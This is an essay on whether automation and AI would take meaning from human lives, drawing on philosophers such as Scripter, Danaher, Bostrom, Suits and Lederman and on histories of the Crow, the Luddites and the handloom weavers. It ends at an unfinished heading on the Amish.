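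Nina Sanders, a Crow curator, said on a University of Chicago podcast that anthropologists had written about warfare and war bonnets and left out the women. Her criticism bears on Lear's evidence, though she did not direct it at him. In her account, men and women both led the Crow until the churches and the federal government pushed women out. Sharon Stewart Peregoy, a Crow elder and state legislator, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Native American women shape how museums frame Indigenous culture* that women quietly supported the men during the move to the reservation. If war was less central to women's lives than Lowie reported, more of Crow life may have survived the end of war than Lear supposed, although it was a woman who said she no longer understood her life.

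In 2020 Sanders curated an exhibition of Crow art at Chicago's Field Museum, after a year of arguing over how to do it. Crow visitors celebrated the opening with a parade, and a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear, who reports the remark, took it as an example of what he had been trying to describe, an old idea returning in a form Plenty Coups could not have foreseen.

### Paid work as the buffalo

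Santiago Mejia, who writes on business ethics, argues that paid work has the place in Western industrial societies that hunting and war had among the Crow. Children go to school to prepare for it and the old retire from it. It separates weekdays from weekends, and many qualities people admire, such as discipline and perseverance, help in a job. It also shapes the lives of people who are not paid, such as a mother at home who brings up her children partly so that they can earn a living. If automation removed most jobs, people would lose their shared idea of what it is to live well, which Mejia calls a crisis of intelligibility.

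He acknowledges that the change would be slower than the Crow's and that some jobs would remain. But he thinks a society that believes in equality can't keep an ideal that only a few of its members can reach. He also thinks it matters little that conquerors imposed the Crow's crisis while ours would come from within, since most workers would have no say in ours either.

The difference matters more than he allows, because the Crow lost their land, their food and their freedom along with the hunt. Sanders describes people starving on the reservation. We therefore can't use their despair to judge how much harm comes from losing a central activity by itself. The evidence from Marienthal has the same weakness. Mejia relies on it too, comparing the villagers who could recall nothing worth mentioning about their free time to Plenty Coups.

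Taylor also points out that if concert life disappeared tomorrow, a violinist would suffer a hard blow but could still be a wife, a churchgoer or a campaigner, since success in those roles never depended on the violin. A Crow warrior had no such separate roles, since even a father's task was to teach his sons to be warriors. Mass automation would fall somewhere between the two cases, because the violinist could not simply find another career, but her marriage and her church would still make sense to her.

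### How fast an ideal can change

Daniel Susskind makes the main reply to arguments like Mejia's. He argues that how much meaning people find in work depends on the person, the job, the place and the period, a view Scripter calls the contingency thesis. In *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, Susskind (2023) offers ancient Greece as evidence. Aristotle thought the life of an artisan or tradesman was incompatible with excellence, and Thebes barred anyone who had been in trade in the previous ten years from holding office.

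Modern attitudes to work also vary. In a survey of seventeen rich countries, only a quarter of adults mentioned their job when asked what gave their life meaning, though work was still one of the most common answers in most of the countries. Susskind also doubts that findings from societies built around work would hold in one where most adults had no job.

Mejia can accept nearly all of this. He limits his claim to the modern West and says that ideals can survive widespread disappointment, since people with pointless jobs usually want better ones. But he rejects Susskind's suggestion that work matters to people because they spend so much of their lives on it. Mejia says that by this reasoning we should find meaning in sleep. Susskind could answer that sleep is hardly an activity, but television is a harder case for him, because people spend years watching it and few call it a source of meaning.

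So the two mostly agree that the ideal could change, but it is unclear how long that would take. The economist Daron Acemoglu, replying to Susskind, thought it unwise to assume that most of this generation, or even the next, could adapt without losing meaning. One reason for caution comes from South Africa, where unemployment has been very high for decades. Hannah Dawson and Liz Fouksman, whose research Susskind cites, found that many jobless people there still believed that income should come from work.

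Some philosophers say that people already have good alternatives to work, and Danaher adds that most jobs are bad for those who do them. Carlo Cordasco and Carissa Véliz suggest civic life and games as other sources of self-esteem. In *Self‑Esteem and Technological Unemployment* (2025), they also argue that holding back AI to protect self-esteem would fail. One reason it might fail is that a man who kept his job only because the law banned software that could do it better would know that nobody needed him to do it.

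Kim and Scheller-Wolf think these alternatives lack something that jobs provide, which they call a platform. In one of their examples, a scientist at the drug company Merck suggested that a medicine for animals might treat river blindness in people, and the company developed it and gave it away to anyone who needed it. Working alone, he could have had the same idea and helped almost no one. They grant that parents and homemakers contribute a great deal without pay, but say that for very many people a job is the best chance to contribute.

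The Merck example is better evidence for the value of organisations than for the value of wages. Wikipedia's editors and lifeboat crews also achieve together what none of them could alone, and most are unpaid. A society with few jobs could build more organisations like these, but it would have to do so quickly for people who now have access to them mainly through an employer.

### A translator of fifty

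Scripter accepts the contingency thesis and grants that good alternatives to work exist. But he argues, in five steps, that people can still suffer a serious loss.

1. An activity gives a life meaning partly through the history that a person has with it.
2. Many people have built up such a history in their jobs, in a society that honours them for it.
3. Automation can end those jobs suddenly, and whole occupations with them.
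4. Another activity may be just as worthwhile, but the person has no history with it and may lack the skill or the desire to take it up.
5. The loss can therefore be real, and in some cases permanent, even when there are plenty of other sources of meaning.

Scripter's argument depends mostly on its first step, and he draws on several philosophers to support it. Bernard Williams wrote of ground projects, the undertakings that give a person a reason to go on living. Michael Cholbi holds that a life has meaning when a person has a practical identity, a description under which she values herself, and welcomes a future spent living up to it. Samuel Mortimer says that a worker makes a job meaningful by committing to it. Scripter amends this view because people can't commit to something new just by deciding to. He calls all these views "thick" because they imply that meaning takes years to form.

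Suppose a translator of fifty has spent half her life translating Portuguese novels into English. Within two years her publishers switch to software, and a guaranteed income replaces her fees. Part of her loss comes from the society around her, because her friends still have jobs and she hesitates when a stranger asks what she does. The rest comes from her own past. She had planned to translate everything by one neglected novelist, and she has arranged her reading, her travels and many of her friendships around the language. A neighbour invites her to join a good choir, but she can't read music, and at fifty she has little wish to become a beginner at something she never cared about.

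Scripter has names for the translator's two losses. A meaning whack is the sudden loss of a source of meaning in one life, and a meaning wipe is the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or a role. If one publisher had dismissed her, she would have suffered only the whack and could have looked for another publisher. She could have finished her career if software had replaced translators over forty years, even though the trade would have disappeared. Scripter fears that AI will cause both kinds of loss at once. The translator now faces what he calls the accessibility problem, in which alternatives exist but she can't turn them into meaning in her own life.

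Her position still differs from the Crow warrior's, because she can translate the novelist at her kitchen table and it will be translation in the full sense. But she can no longer give readers a book they couldn't otherwise read. She has kept most of what mattered to her if she translated mainly for love of the sentences, but lost most of it if she did it for the readers.

Scripter thinks Mejia reached roughly the right conclusion but didn't explain how a cultural crisis makes an individual's life less meaningful. He says intelligibility can't be the link, because an economist who loses her job to a machine may understand exactly what has happened and feel no better. This objection is a little unfair, because Mejia is concerned with whether people know what would count as living well, and the economist may understand the labour market perfectly without knowing that. But Mejia does need to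 explain why the loss hurts some people more than others, and the translator's history provides an explanation.

Retirement is the most obvious test of Scripter's argument. If meaning depends heavily on a long history with a job, people should suffer when they retire, but Hetschko and colleagues found that Germans who retired from work were as satisfied afterwards as before. Scripter could reply that satisfaction is not the same as meaning, or that a retired translator leaves behind a profession that still exists and whose members still respect what she did. The second reply is better, but it implies that losing a long-held job does limited harm by itself. Much depends on whether the loss was expected and whether other people still value the work.

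Scripter does not conclude that society should preserve every job. The end of war between the Plains tribes was a terrible loss for men whose lives had prepared them to fight, but it also meant that fewer people died. He wants governments to recognise that a guaranteed income would address only part of the harm, and he has some sympathy for slowing AI down. That would give the translator time to finish translating her novelist and students time to choose something else.

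### People born after the jobs have gone

Scripter's argument does not cover people who have never built a life around a job. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, whom Scripter quotes, expects his own generation to grieve for work but says that people who have never known it may have nothing to mourn. The translator's granddaughter could form her ground projects around whatever people do with their days by then. Kim and Scheller-Wolf's argument would still apply to her, because she would need some organisation to act through whether or not her grandmother had a career.

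People born soon after the change may still suffer from it. Taylor describes despair, drinking and dropping out of school passing from one generation to the next in communities that have lost their way of life. Grief can last even longer. Crow men once made war shields based on their visions. On the reservation, their hungry families could no longer use the shields, and collectors acquired dozens of them for the Field Museum. When Sanders first saw them there, more than a century after the buffalo had gone, she felt that she was meeting her ancestors, and her first instinct was to weep. But she was mourning dispossession as well as a lost way of life, and automation need not involve dispossession.

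## A world in which machines do everything better

The translator's granddaughter may have no career to mourn, but she will still need something to do. In a solved world, machines would do every useful task better than she could, so she could not spend her time being useful. Philosophers who use this world as a thought experiment assume that the machines are safe and that everyone gets a fair share of what the machines produce, then ask which activities would still be worth a person's time.

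### Danaher's two claims

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hasten its end. He also argues that automation threatens people's well-being outside work, because it blocks achievement and makes the world harder to understand. The machines that end bad jobs may therefore also take away much of what people hoped to do instead.

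*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) criticises the system that contains both good and bad jobs, without claiming that people who enjoy their work are deluded. Danaher describes this system as a collective action problem, in which each person acts sensibly and most end up worse off. A junior lawyer who answers emails at midnight improves her chances of promotion, but once all her colleagues do the same, they lose their evenings and none of them gains an advantage. Danaher also objects to insecure contracts, unequal pay and employers' power over their staff, and thinks technology is making all of these worse.

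A government could ban midnight work emails without abolishing lawyers' jobs. Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, criticises post-work writers in general for overlooking how far people could change work. Danaher accepts that reform would be the natural response if bad organisation were the only problem, so his case for ending work also depends on the claim that people would live better without jobs. Satisfied retirees offer some support for this claim, but machines have not yet taken over their gardening or the care of their grandchildren.

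Automation might not start with drudgery, as O'Neill and colleagues' comparison of occupations suggested. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well, most of them done on a computer. The workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with personal relationships. The study leaves out most cleaning and lifting, so it can't show that pleasant work will be automated first across the economy. But it suggests that AI may take over office tasks that workers enjoy as well as those they dislike.

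A separate worry is that people will understand less. A farmer who plants when her software tells her to may get a better harvest without knowing why. Danaher fears that people who depend on such systems will develop a kind of superstition about them. But she could also use the same software to learn more about soil and weather than her grandparents knew. The loss of understanding is harder to avoid if the machines' reasoning becomes too complicated for any human to follow, even when it is explained.

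### A doctor and a diagnostic system

Danaher and Nyholm argue that an achievement gap arises when a machine does the part of a task that earned a person credit. They hold that the size of an achievement depends on the value of the result, how much the person's own actions caused it, how much effort or time it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, tests the idea on medicine.

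Suppose a dermatologist has spent twenty years learning to tell melanomas from harmless moles. She notices a melanoma that most of her colleagues would have missed, and a surgeon removes it in time. This is an achievement by all four criteria. Her clinic then installs a system that compares each photograph with millions of earlier cases. The next time, the system finds the melanoma and she confirms it. The patient benefits just as much, but the dermatologist's contribution is smaller and takes almost no effort.

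Scripter accepts that the dermatologist has lost something, but he does not accept that medicine as a whole now offers less achievement. A general practitioner in rural West Virginia can use the same system to catch cancers that only a specialist in a big city would have caught before, which Scripter calls achievement spread. The dermatologist can also spend the time she saves on surgery or on comforting frightened patients, which he calls an achievement swap. The economist Steven McMullen told him that statistical software had caused such a swap in economics, where researchers replaced laborious calculations with conceptual work that is also difficult but more enjoyable.

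One could object that the practitioner in West Virginia doesn't deserve much credit either, since the software found the cancer. Scripter considers a healer who cures every illness with a touch. She does enormous good, but it takes no effort, so it is hardly an achievement. He replies that diagnosis is only one part of a doctor's job and that the rest remains difficult. This is a good reply as long as the rest of the job stays difficult. Scripter grants that if a device let anyone cure by touch, practicing medicine could stop being an achievement at all, and in a solved world every clinic would have something like that device.

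Other critics disagree about what people lose. Danaher and Nyholm present the achievement gap as the reverse of a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody is to blame. Tigard (2021) rejects that comparison in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, though he shares their general concern. Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther think the problem is more serious, because people would also lose the chance to try. If a machine always diagnoses better, a dermatologist can't sensibly set out to save a patient by examining a mole herself.

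### Bostrom's five answers

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom takes the thought experiment further than Danaher and imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort serves no practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, explains its distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. A woman who is redundant in the shallow sense has no job, but she can still run to get fit or study to learn Italian. If she is redundant in the deep sense, tiny machines condition her muscles and an edit to her brain gives her Italian while she sleeps, so she no longer has a practical reason to run or study either.

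Bostrom thinks a culture of leisure, with better education in hobbies, conversation and the arts, could solve the shallow problem, but the deep problem worries him more. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he compared needs such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts in shape. The Independent describes his answers as "five rings of defence" against futility. Critics of such answers object that any purpose left in a solved world would be fake, but this objection is stronger against some of the five answers than others.

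Pleasure is the simplest of them. Bostrom suspects that it may be the most important good in utopia, and that people who look down on it would change their minds if they tried what advanced technology could offer. Enjoying something doesn't require a purpose, so a person can do it without inventing a fake one. For the same reason, pleasure doesn't replace the purpose she has lost. On Wolf's account, the retired bricklayer counting birds in the rain has a meaning in life that a contented person on a perfect drug lacks.

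Bostrom then adds rich experience, such as pleasure in beauty or in understanding a truth. A string quartet can be beautiful even if a machine wrote it, so the listener's response to it is real too. But listening produces nothing, and the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must produce something good, which nobody in a solved world could do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. Hammerton finds this theory worth considering, but points out that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals or explain how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning.

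People also do many things for their own sake. A dancer isn't trying to get across the room, so a machine that crosses it faster takes nothing from her. The charge of fakery fails here too. But people often enjoy an activity partly because of what it produces, as a gardener enjoys digging because she wants to eat the beans. If she could have unlimited beans without digging, she might still dig, but perhaps with less enthusiasm.

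For people who want something to strive for, Bostrom proposes artificial purposes, such as golf. The golfer adopts the goal of using a club to get a ball into eighteen holes, so asking a machine to place the ball in the hole would not achieve it. The charge that the purpose is fake is most plausible here, because she chose the goal in order to have one. Danaher answers that the skill, friendship and disappointment in a game are all real. That seems right, and her good round is a real success. But nobody except her playing partners would be worse off if she had not played, and some people want a purpose that others depend on.

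Culture and relationships come closest to giving people a purpose that requires their own effort. If a father wants a scarf that his daughter knitted, no machine can make it for him, however well it knits. Her effort is necessary to the result, so her purpose is as real as it would be today. The same may be true of cooking for a friend or singing at a funeral. This answer works only while people care who does these things. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, said that a friend of his still preferred to talk to him about her problems, but that she knew people who would rather talk to an AI.

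Bostrom accepts that machines might take over even the closest kinds of care. He suggests that loving parents might hand their child to a robot that teaches better and never loses its temper, since keeping the job for themselves would be selfish. This seems to overlook that a child may want her father at bedtime because he is her father, even if a robot would be more patient.

Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), another review, objects that Bostrom relies too much on social sources of purpose and barely mentions the Eastern traditions that discourage attachment to purpose. People raised in such a tradition might not feel they had lost much in a solved world.

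### Suits and the utopia of games

Bostrom's example of golf follows an older argument by the philosopher Bernard Suits, who published *The Grasshopper* in 1978. Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. His full definition has three main parts:

- a goal that someone can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole
- rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there by hand
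- a willingness to accept those rules because they make the game possible

Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines supply everything anyone could want, including knowledge. A man there who builds a house with hammer and nails could have had one at the touch of a button, so his carpentry is a game. A scientist working on a problem computers have already solved is like someone doing a crossword without looking up the answers. Suits concluded that people in utopia would do nothing but play games. He saw this as a reason to value games more highly, because they are what people would still choose after meeting all their needs.

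Suits's conclusion is too sweeping if Bostrom is right about relationships. The daughter's knitting isn't an unnecessary obstacle, because there is no quicker way to make a scarf that she has knitted. Listening to music isn't a game either, since the listener faces no obstacle. But his argument covers much of what people now call work, including most of science.

Unlike Suits, Danaher also requires a game to be trivial, meaning that winning serves no higher purpose. He still thinks a life of games could be good, and he argues for this mainly by comparing it to a life of craft. A master furniture-maker loves doing the job well but has to cut corners if customers won't pay for the time it takes. If she didn't need to sell anything, she could make every joint as well as she knew how. Danaher points out that people who forge swords by hand today are already close to playing a game, since machines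 can make swords more efficiently.

He also argues that people might have a duty to withdraw into games. If self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, someone who insists on driving puts others at risk for her own satisfaction, and the same could become true of doctors who insist on making diagnoses themselves. This is a good reason to let machines do the useful work, but it doesn't show that games would be an adequate substitute for that work.

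In *A post-work world would be a solipsistic nightmare*, Rousse draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger to argue that people come to understand the world by trying, failing and being answerable to others, and that they do this mainly at work. Without work, he thinks, they would become spectators of life. Games meet part of this objection, because a goalkeeper who fails has to face her team afterwards. But a structural engineer is answerable to people who could die if she makes a mistake, and no game that is trivial in Danaher's sense can have stakes like that.

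Suits anticipated that many people would refuse a life made up only of games. At the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which utopia's inhabitants decide that such a life is hardly worth living. They begin to persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-built ones and that solved scientific problems need solving again. Suits therefore raised the idea that such purposes are fake himself, and he left it unresolved.

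### Chess after computers and pilgrimage after cars

Chess is the usual example of a game that people kept playing after machines surpassed them. IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today a phone can beat any human. Yet the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Some of those accounts are idle, and the pandemic and a popular television series brought in many players, but computers clearly did not end the game's popularity.

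This supports Suits less than it seems to. Chess was a game before computers could play it, and nearly everyone who played already knew that someone else was better. The best players had the most to lose. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He said that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Participation figures don't reflect a loss like his, because millions of new amateurs far outnumber one retired champion.

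Pilgrimage is a better test, because people once had to walk. Levenstrong (2026), in *After Automation, Meaning Shines Brighter*, writes that fewer than a thousand people completed the Camino de Santiago, the old pilgrim route across northern Spain, in 1985. Nearly 500,000 did so in 2024, according to the cathedral's pilgrim office. Most now fly to the start. Levenstrong argues that cars and planes gave the walk a new meaning by making it a choice. To earn the official certificate, the church requires walkers to cover at least the last hundred kilometres on foot, a rule that was unnecessary when there was no easier way to arrive. In Suits's terms, the pilgrims have accepted an unnecessary obstacle.

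The revival also took planning. In the 1980s a priest named Elías Valiña drove along the route painting yellow marks on rocks and barns to guide walkers. Other practices never came back. Levenstrong notes, for example, that nobody washes laundry in the river for pleasure. He suggests that a practice returns if it has a skill worth learning, a reward people can feel in their bodies and a story that a community recognises. Baking bread has all three. He chose these criteria to fit his examples, so they are a weak guide to which of today's jobs might survive as pastimes.

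The Camino example has two limits. Most pilgrims walk for a few days or weeks and then go home, often to a job, so the route's popularity is evidence that people like it as a break from ordinary life, not as a replacement for it. Many pilgrims would also reject the word "game", and Danaher himself says it is wrong to describe religion as a game, because believers don't regard what they do as trivial. The Camino is still good evidence that a practice can outlive the need for it, but perhaps practices do so best when people believe they serve a purpose beyond the practice itself.

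Levenstrong's colleague Lauren Grubaugh Thomas replied that only some people would be free to choose meaningful practices in this way. She pointed to Black women authors who were losing book contracts because software had wrongly flagged their writing as AI-generated. These authors can still write for love, but they lost their readers against their will.

### Lederman on discovery and grief

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), Harvey Lederman describes weekly fits of dread at the thought that everyone may soon lose their job. He grew up thinking that making a discovery was one of the best things a person could do, and he first asks whether the loss of discovery could justify that dread. Machines might make every discovery before people can, and a place can only be discovered once. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole a month after Roald Amundsen and was devastated to find his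 rival's flag.

Lederman nevertheless came to think that being first has no value in itself. Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin saved many lives, and nobody would think any less of his life if it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier. Lederman concludes that the value of a discovery lies in what it brings about, including the discoverer's joy and understanding.

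The example is less comforting than he suggests. The alien kept penicillin to itself, so Fleming still had patients to save. In a solved world, machines would already have cured those patients. A human who later found the same drug would have the joy and the understanding, but she would save nobody, and saving lives is what made Fleming's life so admirable.

Lederman thinks that meeting other people's needs is good in itself, so a world without needs would lack something valuable. But he denies that such a world would be worse overall, and he finds it narcissistic to regret the end of disease because nobody would be left to rescue. He expects love, friendship, new art and freely chosen projects to more than make up for the loss. He adds that no machine can take over the task of shaping one's own character. In Bostrom's utopia, however, technology could alter a person's character directly,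 so people would still have to choose what to become but might no longer have to work at it.

Lederman compares the grief that remains after work is gone to grief over the declining dialects in the Italian valley where his wife's family lives. The dialects have separate words for boiled, dried and seasoned chestnuts, and a name for every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures. Young people now drive up too fast to name the places. The older villagers miss the old life but don't want it back, because they could not be sure of a meal then. Lederman thinks it is reasonable to grieve for work in the same way, even if the world is better without it.

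Readers of the essay disagreed about how common such grief would be. One objected that most people, unlike academics, can't find real meaning without objectives that go beyond games. Lederman answered that academics probably depend on their work more than other people do. Another reader, four years into retirement, said he didn't look for meaning and was happy with films, books and video games. These are only two opinions, but the second suggests that some people may not miss purpose much.

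### Mathematicians in 2026

When Lederman wrote, the loss of discovery to machines was still a prospect. He reported that the mathematician Terence Tao imagined AI proving thousands of theorems at once. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Mathematics is therefore the closest example of that loss, although people still choose most of the questions.

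The public reactions so far concern the proofs more than the mathematicians' own sense of purpose. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had published Lederman's essay on his blog, called his post about the October results "The Mathocalypse". Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture, said the AI's proof used a completely new construction. Her comment expresses admiration, but we can't tell from it whether she was sorry not to have found the proof herself.

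After an Anthropic model disproved two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened its proof. This looks like one of Scripter's achievement swaps, since people improved on a discovery the machine had made. Credit also still matters. The outside experts who accepted OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, a problem in mathematical physics, complained that it had not properly credited the earlier human work it relied on.

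Akshay Venkatesh, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, has written that mechanisation will change our understanding of what mathematics is. Lederman thinks Venkatesh is suggesting that mathematicians might come to value human understanding more than answers. If they did, they would lose much less, since a proof a machine found first can still be worth understanding. But Lederman admits that this wouldn't console him, because he was trained to produce knowledge, not just to acquire it.

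The mathematician William Thurston had defended a similar view in 1994, and his career is a small test of it. As a young man he proved so many theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began advising students to avoid the subject. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. Thurston thought that plenty of good questions remained, and that he had driven people away by publishing results without passing on the way of thinking behind them. In his later research on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his ideas and left more of the theorems for others to prove, and the field grew. An AI could also explain its proofs well, but someone would have to stop it from proving the theorems that Thurston would have left to others.

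## The Luddites and the Amish, communities that tried to control machines

A group that wants to limit the use of a machine has to agree on a rule and get people to keep it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, tried to impose such rules by force in 1811 and 1812. The Amish, a Christian people of North America who travel by horse and buggy, have made such rules through their churches for more than a century.

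### What the Luddites wanted

"Luddite" now means someone who dislikes new technology, but many of the original Luddites were skilled workers who used complicated machines every day. They signed their threats with the name Ned Ludd. In the story, Ludd was an apprentice whose master told him to "square his needles", meaning to adjust his knitting frame, and he flattened them with a hammer instead. Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, describes three groups who used the name, each with its own complaint.

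| Workers | Region | Machine they attacked | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework knitters, who made stockings | East Midlands | Wide knitting frames | Low piece rates, shoddy goods and untrained labour |
| Croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth | Yorkshire | Shearing frames | The machine replaced their whole craft |
| Cotton weavers | Lancashire and Cheshire | Steam-powered looms | Falling piece rates and the threat to weaving at home |

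Most knitters rented their frames and owed the rent whether or not they had work. They knitted proper stockings as tubes. Stockings cut and sewn from the flat cloth made on wide frames were cheaper and weaker. Knitters had already used wide frames for pantaloons, and nobody had objected. They objected to making stockings on them because the work took so little skill that merchants could hire women and apprentices for less, and because the poor stockings gave the trade a bad name. They also believed that their charter from Charles II allowed them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods.

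They chose their targets accordingly. Early in 1811, knitters entered workshops and removed the jack-wires from wide frames, which stopped the frames without doing lasting damage. When the merchants would not compromise, a crowd broke fifty frames in the village of Arnold. At Bulwell that November, defenders shot one attacker dead. The other attackers broke into the house and smashed the wide frames and the furniture, but left the standard frames alone. In Yorkshire, a small master called James Brook had bought a shearing frame but taken it apart for fear of the Luddites. They smashed the pieces and did not touch his hand shears.

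The knitters' demands protected trained men partly at the expense of women, and some Luddites broke frames because women were operating them. Yet in April 1812 two men shot and wounded a merchant who had reportedly cut two women's wages and told them to complain to Ned Ludd.

Bargaining nearly worked. In March 1811 the Nottingham merchants recommended paying the old prices, and in November some agreed to pay more. The knitters published the names of the firms that signed one agreement, which implied that other firms' frames were still at risk. But trade was bad, and a merchant who ignored an agreement could undersell those who kept it, so none of the agreements lasted.

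### How the state put them down

In early 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, although Lord Byron spoke against the bill. Nottingham's town clerk had warned that his informers would stop talking if their evidence could send a man to the gallows. Randall thinks the law was useless for prosecuting anyone, but that fear of hanging and the arrival of more troops quietened the East Midlands.

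The knitters then petitioned for a law to regulate their trade, and collected more than 10,000 signatures in a few days. The House of Lords rejected a weakened version of their bill in July. Lord Sidmouth, the home secretary, said he hoped nobody would try to introduce such a principle again.

In the north, croppers could scare the owners of small workshops into giving up their machines, but the large mills were fortified. At Rawfolds mill in April 1812, the owner and a party of soldiers fired on attackers from behind stone barricades, fatally wounding two. Gunmen later killed another mill owner, William Horsfall. In Lancashire, rioters burned down a mill with about 170 power looms. The government had perhaps 35,000 soldiers and militiamen available, and its officers used spies, night raids and probably torture. The main movement ended with mass hangings in January 1813.

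Occasional attacks continued until 1817, according to Knitting Together, a website on the history of the East Midlands knitting industry. In June 1816 a raid on John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough caused £6,000 of damage, and he moved the business to Devon.

Historians disagree about whether the Luddites were close to revolution, as E. P. Thompson believed, or were using machine-breaking as a calculated tactic in a trade dispute, as Malcolm Thomis argued. Randall thinks the mix of the two varied by place and month. The attacks gained some workers time. One Lancashire firm gave up its power looms, and the small Yorkshire masters did not use their shearing frames for a while. But in 1817 the croppers told Parliament that over a third of the roughly 3,400 men in their trade had no work and that fewer than a quarter were fully employed.

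### The rise and fall of the handloom weavers

Cotton weavers had more time than the croppers, because the power loom took decades to replace them. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) describes how spinning machines made yarn so cheap in the 1780s that merchants needed many more weavers. Britain had nearly 250,000 weavers at the peak, between about 1810 and 1820. In the best years they earned two or three times as much as a labourer. They worked in their own cottages and usually took Monday off as well as Sunday.

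Allen argues that these high earnings helped bring about the power loom. William Horrocks's loom of 1803, the first to succeed commercially, carried the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, while a good hand weaver managed 65. It could still be profitable because a factory ran it 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women, who earned less than hand weavers. A new machine for preparing the thread also let each woman run two looms.

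Allen calculated that, at the prices of 1800 to 1814, a power loom had to make 38 crossings a minute to earn its owner a 15 per cent return, close to what Horrocks had achieved. If hand weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, their cloth would have been cheaper, and a power loom would have needed about 64 crossings a minute just to break even. Looms did not reach that speed until about 1822, so the weavers' higher earnings hastened their replacement. The Luddites' demand for the old prices had the same weakness, since higher pay gives an employer more reason to buy machines unless the workers can keep them out.

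Weavers' earnings collapsed after the Battle of Waterloo in 1815. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and discharged soldiers and Irish migrants crowded into the trade. Power looms were not the main cause of the collapse at first, because Britain had only about 2,400 of them in 1813. As they spread, the price of cloth fell and weavers' earnings fell with it. By the middle of the century, building labourers earned three or four times as much as hand weavers. The number of cotton hand weavers stayed near its peak until about 1830, then fell to roughly 40,000 by 1850.

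Unlike the men of Marienthal, who had too little to do, a weaver in the 1830s worked longer hours than his father had and earned much less. He also lost standing and control over his time. His household had been a workshop, where his wife might have a second loom and his children wound the thread. The mills preferred to hire women and young people, so he might end up living on his daughter's wages. Thompson describes weaving villages with their own poets, botanists and mathematicians, where people hated the factory bell.

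### How far living standards fell

Historians still argue about how industrialisation affected workers as a whole. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson calculated that manual workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein replied in 1998 that the average working-class family's standard of living had improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Part of the difference comes from how they measured prices and unemployment.

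Averages also hide how unevenly the gains were shared. Allen found that building labourers in Lancashire became steadily better off, farm labourers barely gained and hand weavers became desperately poor. In his view, the dispute is really about this growing inequality.

Historians disagree about the weavers too. Duncan Bythell argued in 1969 that many of them were women, children or part-time workers who found other jobs fairly quickly. Thompson thought the weavers' long decline was a disaster and that Parliament could have softened it. Bythell's argument is most convincing for young weavers. A man of fifty with a loom in his cottage went hungry, but was otherwise in much the same position as Scripter's translator.

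### Whether the chapels consoled weavers or organised them

Many weavers belonged to Methodist chapels, part of a Protestant movement that John Wesley founded in the eighteenth century. Thompson argued that Methodism taught workers the discipline that factory owners wanted and gave them an emotional outlet on Sundays. He thought religious revivals tended to follow political defeats because people who had lost hope of a better life on earth hoped for one in heaven instead.

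Eric Hobsbawm doubted this sequence because Methodism and radical politics often grew in the same places at the same time. Robert Wearmouth showed that chapels taught working men to speak in public, keep accounts and run meetings. Chartists, who campaigned for the vote for all men, borrowed the Methodists' weekly classes and open-air camp meetings.

Both accounts fit the area around Halifax. Jabez Bunting, the senior Methodist minister there, opposed the Luddites and was dismayed that six of the seventeen men hanged at York in January 1813 were sons of Methodists. Ben Rushton, a local handloom weaver and Methodist preacher, became a leading Chartist. The national Wesleyan leadership was hostile to radicals, while breakaway groups such as the Primitive Methodists were more sympathetic. A chapel's politics probably depended a good deal on whether ministers or weavers ran it.

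### What helped the next generation

Parliament rejected proposals for a minimum rate for weaving in the 1830s. In 1841 a royal commission advised the weavers to leave their trade and keep their children out of it. Most of the children did go into other work, often in the mills, and they eventually won some of what the Luddites had wanted. An act of 1847 limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours' work a day. In 1853, almost forty years before a pope endorsed trade unions, employers and power-loom weavers in Blackburn agreed on a standard list of piece rates. In 1874 Parliament abolished the rents that stocking knitters paid for their frames.

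These gains came slowly, through unions and legislation as well as industrial growth. A weaver who was 25 in 1805, when the trade was prosperous, would have been 73 when the Blackburn weavers got their list. His grandchildren might have benefited, which supports Acemoglu's doubt that one generation, or even two, can be relied on to adapt.

### How an Amish church decides

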